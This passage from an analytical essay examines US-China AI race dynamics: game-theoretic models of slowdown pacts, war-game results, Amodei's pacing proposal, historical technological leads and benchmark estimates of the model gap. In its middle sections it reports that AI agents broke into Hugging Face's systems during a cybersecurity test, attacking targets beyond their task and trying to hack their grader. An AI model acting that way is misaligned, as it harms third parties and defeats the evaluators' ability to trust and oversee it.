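Later models drop some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when rival firms could keep an agreement to advance at a reduced speed g, where full speed is 1. If one firm cheats by advancing at full speed and the other takes L months to notice, the cheater gains a lasting lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress. With an agreed speed of one half and a six-month delay, the lead is three months. Racing is always an equilibrium in this model. Slowing down together is also an equilibrium if the danger of disaster is large enough compared with the profit from extra capability.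 When the danger is small, no agreement holds, however quickly the firms detect cheating.

A lead can help with this problem, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A follower that secretly breaks an agreement has to catch up first, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But in every version of the model where there was any time to respond, it was shorter after 24 months than at the start.

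*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard choosing between a moratorium and a race with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Losing control of AI may harm a player more than winning would benefit it. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha summarised the results as four possible situations: both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. Sinha noted that the last situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips.

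*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence about followers. In each round, two players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had often moved unsafely was more likely to suffer a setback and lose everything. Players turned to unsafe moves when they fell behind. In the Armstrong model this would do no harm, because the less capable team never wins. In practice, a developer in second place can also have a serious accident, so a lead that makes the leader more careful may make the follower less careful.

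### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Games with human players can include lying, elections and war, which most mathematical models leave out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players. Players came from universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and elsewhere. In at least 25 sessions, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

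Two of the four teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which. Teams may keep their choices secret. Once every team has chosen, a facilitator uses dice and each team's scores for soft, military and cyber power to determine what happens. Radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. When a team deploys it, another dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

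Leaders in these games did not use their lead to be more cautious. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. The company teams had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to stop it from deploying, and in a few, someone used nuclear weapons. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Players made few agreements to slow down, and usually at least one of them cheated. In the games that went well, governments had nearly always cooperated, and players had often paused development before reaching the most advanced systems.

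Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war over AI as they ran more games. They also came to accept the idea of China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They thought America's rivals would need the same guarantee. In the Armstrong model, such a guarantee would lower the follower's enmity, so the leader could take more precautions with the same lead.

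These results are not a forecast. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains the finding that governments reacted too slowly. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were European or American, and nobody knows whether they played Chinese leaders realistically.

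Because each turn covers two years, the game can't show whether a lead as small as six months would have mattered. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, but two developers six months apart would usually do so too.

Real companies have also been more cautious than the players, at least after a scare. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Intelligence Rising is more useful as a list of things that could go wrong, and an attack by the runner-up should rank near the top.

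### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

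He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
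3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. For China, Amodei described four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Pacing would still allow companies to train new models. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought researchers could learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could "greatly reduce the risk". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was outlining legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

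The same worry limits the second step. Qian quotes Amodei as saying that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If China keeps its present speed, the United States can delay a given capability only by the length of its lead before China gets there first, whether it slows down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. A lead of six or seven months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A delay that long would require China to slow down as well, or a much longer lead like the one Anthropic wants by 2028.

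Amodei wants AI development to slow down and the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists chip restrictions, protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation among his means of achieving that lead. Sinha saw a tension in asking America to slow down and pull ahead at the same time. He counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a limit on how fast AI improves itself, because while satellites can count missiles, a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

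Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan, because a rule that slows every company equally benefits whichever one is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors as it prepared to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself.

### The replies from Washington, Beijing and the industry

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan, but none of them said how fast development should go.

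Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and he dismissed the warnings as "a hoax" in a phone call broadcast at a conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was speaking. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also reported that he thought the country needed no safeguard except a strong and smart president. Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", in which established firms use rules to hold back newer ones. He wrote that a company with frightening unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

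Sacks has a point about a company that is well ahead of everybody. But in the Armstrong model, a company acting alone can take only as many precautions as its lead over the next company allows, and that lead is smaller than America's lead over China. This is the best reason for Amodei's second step. The lead over China would set the limit only if a binding agreement made the American companies something like a single team.

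Beijing criticized the idea. China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt global efforts to govern AI (reported in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*). The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Beijing wants the chip restrictions lifted, while the essay asked for tighter ones.

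The two governments have since made a little progress. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also noted that a White House accord had recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators.

### Would the leader ever slow down?

A lead allows more caution only if the leader decides at some point that it is far enough ahead. Qian got no clear answer in Washington on when that would be, but inferred from American policy that the answer was "the larger, the better". Qian thinks the obstacle to deciding is mostly psychological, because people overrate China's other strengths, such as talent. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If no measurement can settle how large a lead is enough, people can always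 use "get ahead first" to argue against slowing down.

American companies have used that argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win. It assumes that the lead will last, that rules slow innovation badly, and that being faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects all three assumptions. To dispute the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He argues that an advantage that disappears so quickly can't justify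 a permanent loss of safety.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because percentage gaps shrink when both sides approach the top of a test. Chinese models have still trailed American ones by about seven months on average in the Epoch AI data that ChinaTalk uses. Each American advantage is short-lived, but American companies keep producing new ones. A rule that delays them by a month could therefore keep the lead a month shorter for a long time.

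Abiri has a stronger case when he doubts that rules slow development much, although he acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If caution prevents some of these setbacks, a precaution slows a developer less than in the Armstrong model, and even a small lead would allow a good deal of safety.

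### How the follower responds

The arithmetic behind Amodei's limit takes China's speed as given. But international relations scholars have long used the term "security dilemma" for situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival feel threatened, and the rival's countermeasures leave both less safe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might put more money and people into AI, skip safety tests, or refuse to join any agreement that would freeze it in second place.

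The runners-up in Intelligence Rising and the players who fell behind in the experiment behaved this way, but neither is good evidence of how the Chinese state would behave. China is already short of advanced chips, so it may have little room to go faster, in which case it might respond with theft or sabotage instead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by copying models or secrets, and thinks slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security.

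An American slowdown could also slow China down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk expects that limiting the computing power or AI assistance available to American researchers would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models would shrink it even less, because Chinese developers would also get them later. The delay would give companies more time for testing, but their internal models would keep improving just as fast.

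How much time a leader gains for safety work by slowing down depends on how the follower responds. Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and the United States then halves its speed. Let L be the lead in months, g the leader's new speed and f the follower's new speed, with the old speed as 1. The follower catches up after L/(f − g) months, and by then the leader has gained (1 − g)L/(f − g) months.

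| China's speed after the American slowdown | Months until China draws level | Months gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 8 | 4 |
| Unchanged | 12 | 6 |
| 25% slower | 24 | 12 |
| 50% slower | Never | No limit |

The second row shows Amodei's limit. The third shows his year of extra time, which the United States could get without increasing its lead if China slowed by a quarter, either by agreement or because it had less to copy. Doubling the lead to twelve months would also give the United States a year, but only if China didn't react. If the measures that doubled the lead also made China a quarter faster, the United States would gain eight months. If the United States never slowed down, because no lead seemed large enough, it would gain no extra time.

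## What past technological leads were worth

Countries have led their rivals in important technologies before, for anywhere from months to decades. None of these technologies was much like AI, but unlike players in a war game, the people involved had real rivals and lived with the results.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and kept its monopoly for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Within a month of the first test, the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan, which surrendered days later. After the war, the United States planned to use the monopoly to offset the much larger Soviet army, according to *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), an American air force officer's thesis comparing the leads in radar, atomic weapons and stealth.

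The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all atomic energy and could inspect other countries, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1948, still without a bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. American bombs may have deterred something worse, such as an attack on the aircraft supplying the city, but nobody can show that they did.

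Some people in the West wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. President Truman did neither, and he would have had trouble doing either, since the United States had only about ten bombs in 1946. So the United States never took the final step in the argument for a finish line, in which the leader uses its power to stop its rival from ever catching up. This is some evidence that a leader may be unwilling to take that step, but it is weaker evidence about a leader with thousands of bombs or a way to disarm its rival without killing many people.

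American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Brow attributes much of their error to espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union at least two years' notice of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon closely followed the American design.

The lead in hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from nuclear fusion, was shorter. The United States tested one on 1 November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, but it had about a twenty-fifth of the power. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage bomb, the more powerful kind, until November 1955. The lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The first American device was too big for any aircraft to carry, so the lead in usable weapons was shorter than three years. The United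 States won no obvious concession from the Soviet Union in that time.

### A race with an end point

The Soviet Union led the early space race. It launched the first satellite in October 1957, four months before the United States launched one, and put the first person into orbit in April 1961, ten months ahead. A month later, President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had advised the White House that a Moon landing was a good goal because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet head start would count for little.

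Americans landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its launches, and the Soviet Union gave up on a crewed landing in the 1970s. No other country has landed people there. The American lead has lasted more than half a century, mostly because others stopped trying, and it brought more prestige than power.

Arbel and Tokson accept that the race metaphor may have suited a contest with a "flag-on-the-Moon moment". But the Soviet Union's early firsts in space show that a country can reach one milestone first and lose the next if it requires something different.

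### Why Germany copied a battleship faster than China copied a fighter

HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship, entered service in 1906. Its turbine engines and big guns made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany matched it in three to five years, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

Germany managed this despite its own mistakes. Its navy knew about the new type of design from 1903 but kept working on obsolete ones until late 1905, and its chief, Admiral Tirpitz, obstructed research on turbines. German civilian industry compensated for these mistakes. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that worked about as well as eight-inch British armour, and chemical firms helped make better propellants. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, against 2.3 per cent of German ones.

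Gilli and Gilli compare this with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Stealth aircraft have shapes and materials that make them very hard to detect on radar. China had much more help than Germany. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117, an older American stealth aircraft that had come down in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

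China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. The aircraft entered service around 2017 with weak engines, problems in its flight software and a shape that was easier to detect from the sides and rear. It was worse than the F-22 but not much cheaper. Gilli and Gilli cite a cost of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22.

They attribute the contrast to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now, and tiny errors matter. Three loose screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. A follower therefore needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and workers, which civilian industry no longer supplies as it did in 1906. Soviet spies, for example, learned how the United States made quiet propellers for its submarines, but Soviet milling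 machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

The follower also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later stealth fighter, so no single defector could have passed on what they knew. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the staff who understood the process had left.

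*Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) gives evidence for this from the American side. The idea of stealth was never much of a secret. Soviet analysts had read about the programme in the American trade press by 1975, within a year of the first studies. One of the most important theories behind stealth came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who had published it openly. American companies were better at turning the theory into aircraft, and much of that skill belonged to workers on the shop floor. Kelly Johnson, who founded the advanced projects division at the aircraft maker Lockheed, thought the Soviet Union couldn't have built his SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because it couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

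### What stealth bought, and how the lead narrowed

The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and the United States kept it secret until 1988. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s flew 2 per cent of the attack missions and hit nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets, according to Brow, and Iraq didn't shoot any down. Stealth was thus part of the advantage that Aschenbrenner uses as his model for a lead in superintelligence.

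But the United States designed stealth for a war against the Soviet Union and used it mostly against countries that could never have built it. Brow attributes the length of the lead partly to the Soviet collapse, which removed the main competitor. The failure of a country in economic ruin to copy stealth for thirty years is weak evidence of how long a lead over a rich and determined rival would last.

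Brow puts the end of the general American advantage at 2002. By then nobody had copied the aircraft well, but China and Russia were building layers of defences to keep American forces at a distance. The date is rough because he takes it from the year a Washington think tank first published papers on these defences. Still, a follower can reduce the value of a lead by countering it, which may be cheaper than catching up.

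China has also become much better at making stealth fighters since Gilli and Gilli wrote. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports one analyst's estimate that China had received about 500 J-20s by mid-2026. The United States has 185 F-22s and stopped making them in 2011. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimates that China was building about 120 J-20s a year by late 2025. New J-20s have Chinese engines, which Gilli and Gilli had considered the programme's worst problem.

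These numbers show that tacit knowledge protects a leader only until a follower acquires its own. A country can acquire that knowledge by spending twenty years making a difficult product badly. The numbers don't show that a J-20 can beat an F-22.

### A lead with legal protection

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, delivered its first EUV machines for research in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for mass production around 2019. No other company sells EUV machines. ASML has earned money selling them to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the US government has used the company's lead to hold back China.

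Arbel and Tokson treat EUV and stealth as the strongest exceptions to their view that knowledge leaks. They attribute both leads to industrial capacity, huge investments and tacit manufacturing knowledge. That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has also kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. If China had been able to buy them, its chipmakers would be closer to the frontier, even if no Chinese company could build one.

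Legal barriers complicate Gilli and Gilli's explanation too. In his review of their work in The Diplomat (2019), Robert Farley pointed to export controls, intellectual property law and treaties against proliferation. He argued that such treaties exist because some weapons can spread even though they are hard to copy. Policy, as well as technology, can therefore affect how long a lead lasts. This supports Anthropic's claim that tighter controls could lengthen the American lead in AI, at least for the parts of AI that a government can stop at a border.

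### Using a technology well

A country can have a technology and still fail to benefit from it. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adopting a new way of fighting takes both money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training and operations. On this theory, expensive innovations that need little reorganisation favour rich, established powers. Cheap ones that need a lot of reorganisation can favour newcomers, who have fewer old habits to give up.

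Brow, who borrows Horowitz's theory, uses radar as an example. A German physicist had discovered that objects reflect radio waves, a German inventor had built the first practical device in 1904, and Germany was stronger than Britain in science and industry. But Britain connected its radar stations to control rooms and fighter squadrons, and trained people to run the system. It also kept the stations' purpose so secret that the German air force's intelligence chief never listed them as a threat before the Battle of Britain in 1940.

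The British advantage may be the best historical argument for a small lead. It lasted only for the early years of the war, but it came when Germany was trying to win control of the air over Britain. A lead of the same length in peacetime might have been worth almost nothing. Nobody planning for AI can know whether a crisis will occur during a six-month lead.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies the power of whole economies over several decades. He argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their own industries more widely than their rivals did. He calls this "diffusion", a word Horowitz uses for a technology's spread to other armed forces. American companies pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries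 that people often credit with making America the leading economy.

Ding argues that America rose because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who could use new machine tools in one industry after another. Germany led in much of chemistry but didn't spread mechanisation as widely. Japan later led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and computers spread more widely through the American economy.

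If AI follows this pattern, being six months late with a model will matter little to a country that uses it across its economy for thirty years. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise calls the contest a "diffusion marathon". But Ding's cases concern slow economic growth, so they offer little evidence about a capability that could do great damage in a week, such as a new way to break into computer systems. His theory is therefore compatible with the radar case.

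### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares the military and industrial cases with AI chips and with a finished AI model. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Tacit knowledge | Capital needed | Ease of copying | What a demonstration reveals | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship (1906) | Some | High | Fairly easy for an industrial power | Much of the design | 3–5 years |
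| Atomic bomb (1945) | Some | Very high | Hard, but easier with spies | That it works | 4 years |
| Stealth aircraft (1983) | A lot | Very high | Hard, even with the plans | The shape, but not how to make it | 2–3 decades |
| EUV machines (2006) | A lot | Very high | Very hard | Little about the method | 20 years so far |
| Advanced AI chips | A lot | Very high | Very hard | Little about the method | 1–2 years in quality, by a White House estimate |
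| Frontier AI model | A lot to train, little to run | High to train, almost none to copy | Very easy for anyone with the files | That an approach works | Months |

A finished model is a set of files, unlike anything Gilli and Gilli studied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, a twenty-fifth of the data Chinese hackers took from the Pentagon. The hackers still had to work out how to build an aircraft, but someone who steals a model's files needs only chips and ordinary software to run it.

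Training the next model takes experience, so tacit knowledge could still protect an AI company's lead, though so far it has done so only briefly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about its methods. As Arbel and Tokson point out, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors had learned from o1's release that the approach worked, much as governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. The Soviet Union then needed four years to build a bomb, mainly because it had to produce plutonium. DeepSeek had no similar delay because it already had enough chips.

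Chips, like stealth aircraft and EUV machines, are hard to copy. Making them takes enormous factories and much tacit knowledge, and governments can block their export. The historical cases therefore suggest that leads in models will be short and leads in the hardware behind them longer. The present American lead fits this pattern, since it is large in computing power and small in models. A country that copies a model but has few chips can run fewer copies of it and do fewer experiments to improve it.

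The cases are too few to support more than a rough expectation, and people chose most of them to make a point. Gilli and Gilli compare one quick imitation with one slow one and attribute the difference to complexity. The atomic bomb fits their explanation badly, because it required one of the largest and most complicated industrial projects in history, yet the Soviet Union built one four years after the Americans did. Stalin gave the bomb overwhelming priority, and spies helped. Gilli and Gilli's two cases are not enough to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of how badly the follower wanted the weapon.

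The technologies in these cases also didn't do their own research. Computers came closest. Engineers used them to design stealth aircraft and still use them to design better chips, but people decided what to try. If AI systems take over most AI research, the leader might pull away faster than any leader in the past. But much of the tacit knowledge that protected earlier leaders would then be inside the model, and a thief who copied the model would get that knowledge too.

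## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates of the American lead in AI models in 2026 range from about six weeks to nine months. They vary partly because the lead differs by subject, and a Chinese model can be nearly level in coding but far behind in mathematics. The rest of the variation comes from how analysts combine test results and convert scores into time. Nearly all the estimates give the age of the American model that the best Chinese model has just matched.

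### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark measures general capability for long, because models specialise and the best ones eventually solve nearly all of its tasks. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks, usually with item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams. When some students take a hard exam and others an easy one, their raw marks aren't comparable, so the method uses all the answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

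In the simplest version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses this version.

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' overall scores on benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

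On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8 per cent of the time, a difference that a short test would hardly show.

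The two models look closer than this on individual benchmarks. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 32 per cent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about five times V4's. On a set of science problems, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4 74 per cent, or 1.3 times the odds. The gap normally narrows somewhat on a benchmark, because the total includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can. But 1.3 is so far from 14 that a single number for general capability evidently describes the gap badly in some subjects.

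### From points to months

To convert a gap in points into a lag in time, analysts need a rule for what counts as a match, because new models arrive every few weeks or months and two models almost never have the same score.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the best American score was at most one point higher. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

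The daily figure fluctuates sharply. The table applies the same rule to Epoch AI's scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Last day the best American model was level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 10 December 2025 | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 4 March 2026 | 4.4 |
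| 1 September | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 4 March 2026 | 5.9 |

Kimi K3's release cut the lag by almost three months. The lag then grew by six weeks, although neither country had released a better model. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was still the top American model, with a score of 162.5. The measured gap will be smaller on the day of a big Chinese release than a day earlier or two months later.

Leaps at the frontier cause the opposite distortion, making the gap look smaller than it is. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, apparently closing the gap. But OpenAI had already previewed its reasoning model o1 that September, and the gap reopened on a new set of tests.

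The alternative is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method because a single release affects the result less and the lines show whether the gap is growing. But fitted lines are slow to reflect a change in the trend. If Kimi K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, a line through two years of earlier models would hide it.

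The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the best score is rising. It rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A seven-point gap was therefore equal to a lead of 14 months before reasoning models and is now equal to a lead of six.

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models gives three estimates of the lag from the same scores, depending on the method. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, counting an open model as level unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The lag rose to six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The average gap in scores was eight points, which is nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

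This comparison roughly matches one between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also estimated a four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate is probably too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

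### The American government's eight months

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older than V4. Both organisations had an interest in the answer, because DeepSeek sells access to V4 and CAISI's parent department restricts chip sales to China.

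Much of the disagreement comes from which tests each of them used. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, all of which are public. It fell well behind on three others:

| Test | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public, but CAISI selected them | 71% | 46% | 32% |
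| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | CAISI only | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Its makers and a few others | 79% | 63% | 46% |

Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is fair, or whether its tasks happen to suit American models. The result also depends on how CAISI weights subjects. It counts five subject areas equally, and the visual puzzles were V4's only test of abstract reasoning, so they made up about a fifth of its result.

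But there are good reasons to keep tests secret. A developer can train a model on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and its scores then overstate what it can do on new problems. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

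Epoch AI's index doesn't depend on CAISI's private tests, so it is a better check on CAISI's estimate that V4 lags by eight months. Its September scores put V4 at 149.2, which is a lag of 6.6 months under Epoch's one-point rule and 8.6 months if V4 has to score higher than the American model. CAISI's estimate is therefore reasonable.

This estimate is probably too high for China as a whole. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but two other Chinese models from the same month, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release. The differences between the three models are within the margin of error, so the comparison mainly shows how much an estimate of a national lag can depend on which model the evaluator picks.

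CAISI's other reports show a similar gap. CAISI (2025) didn't estimate the gap in months when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. It found Kimi weaker at hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was over five months older, but better at mathematics. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as capable as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5 to 10 per cent. The assessment left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, so the fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six doesn't prove that China was catching up.

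The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity specifically, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

Percentages make the American lead look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results.

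The gap was 39 rating points. On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, so the American model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent, of the votes between the two.

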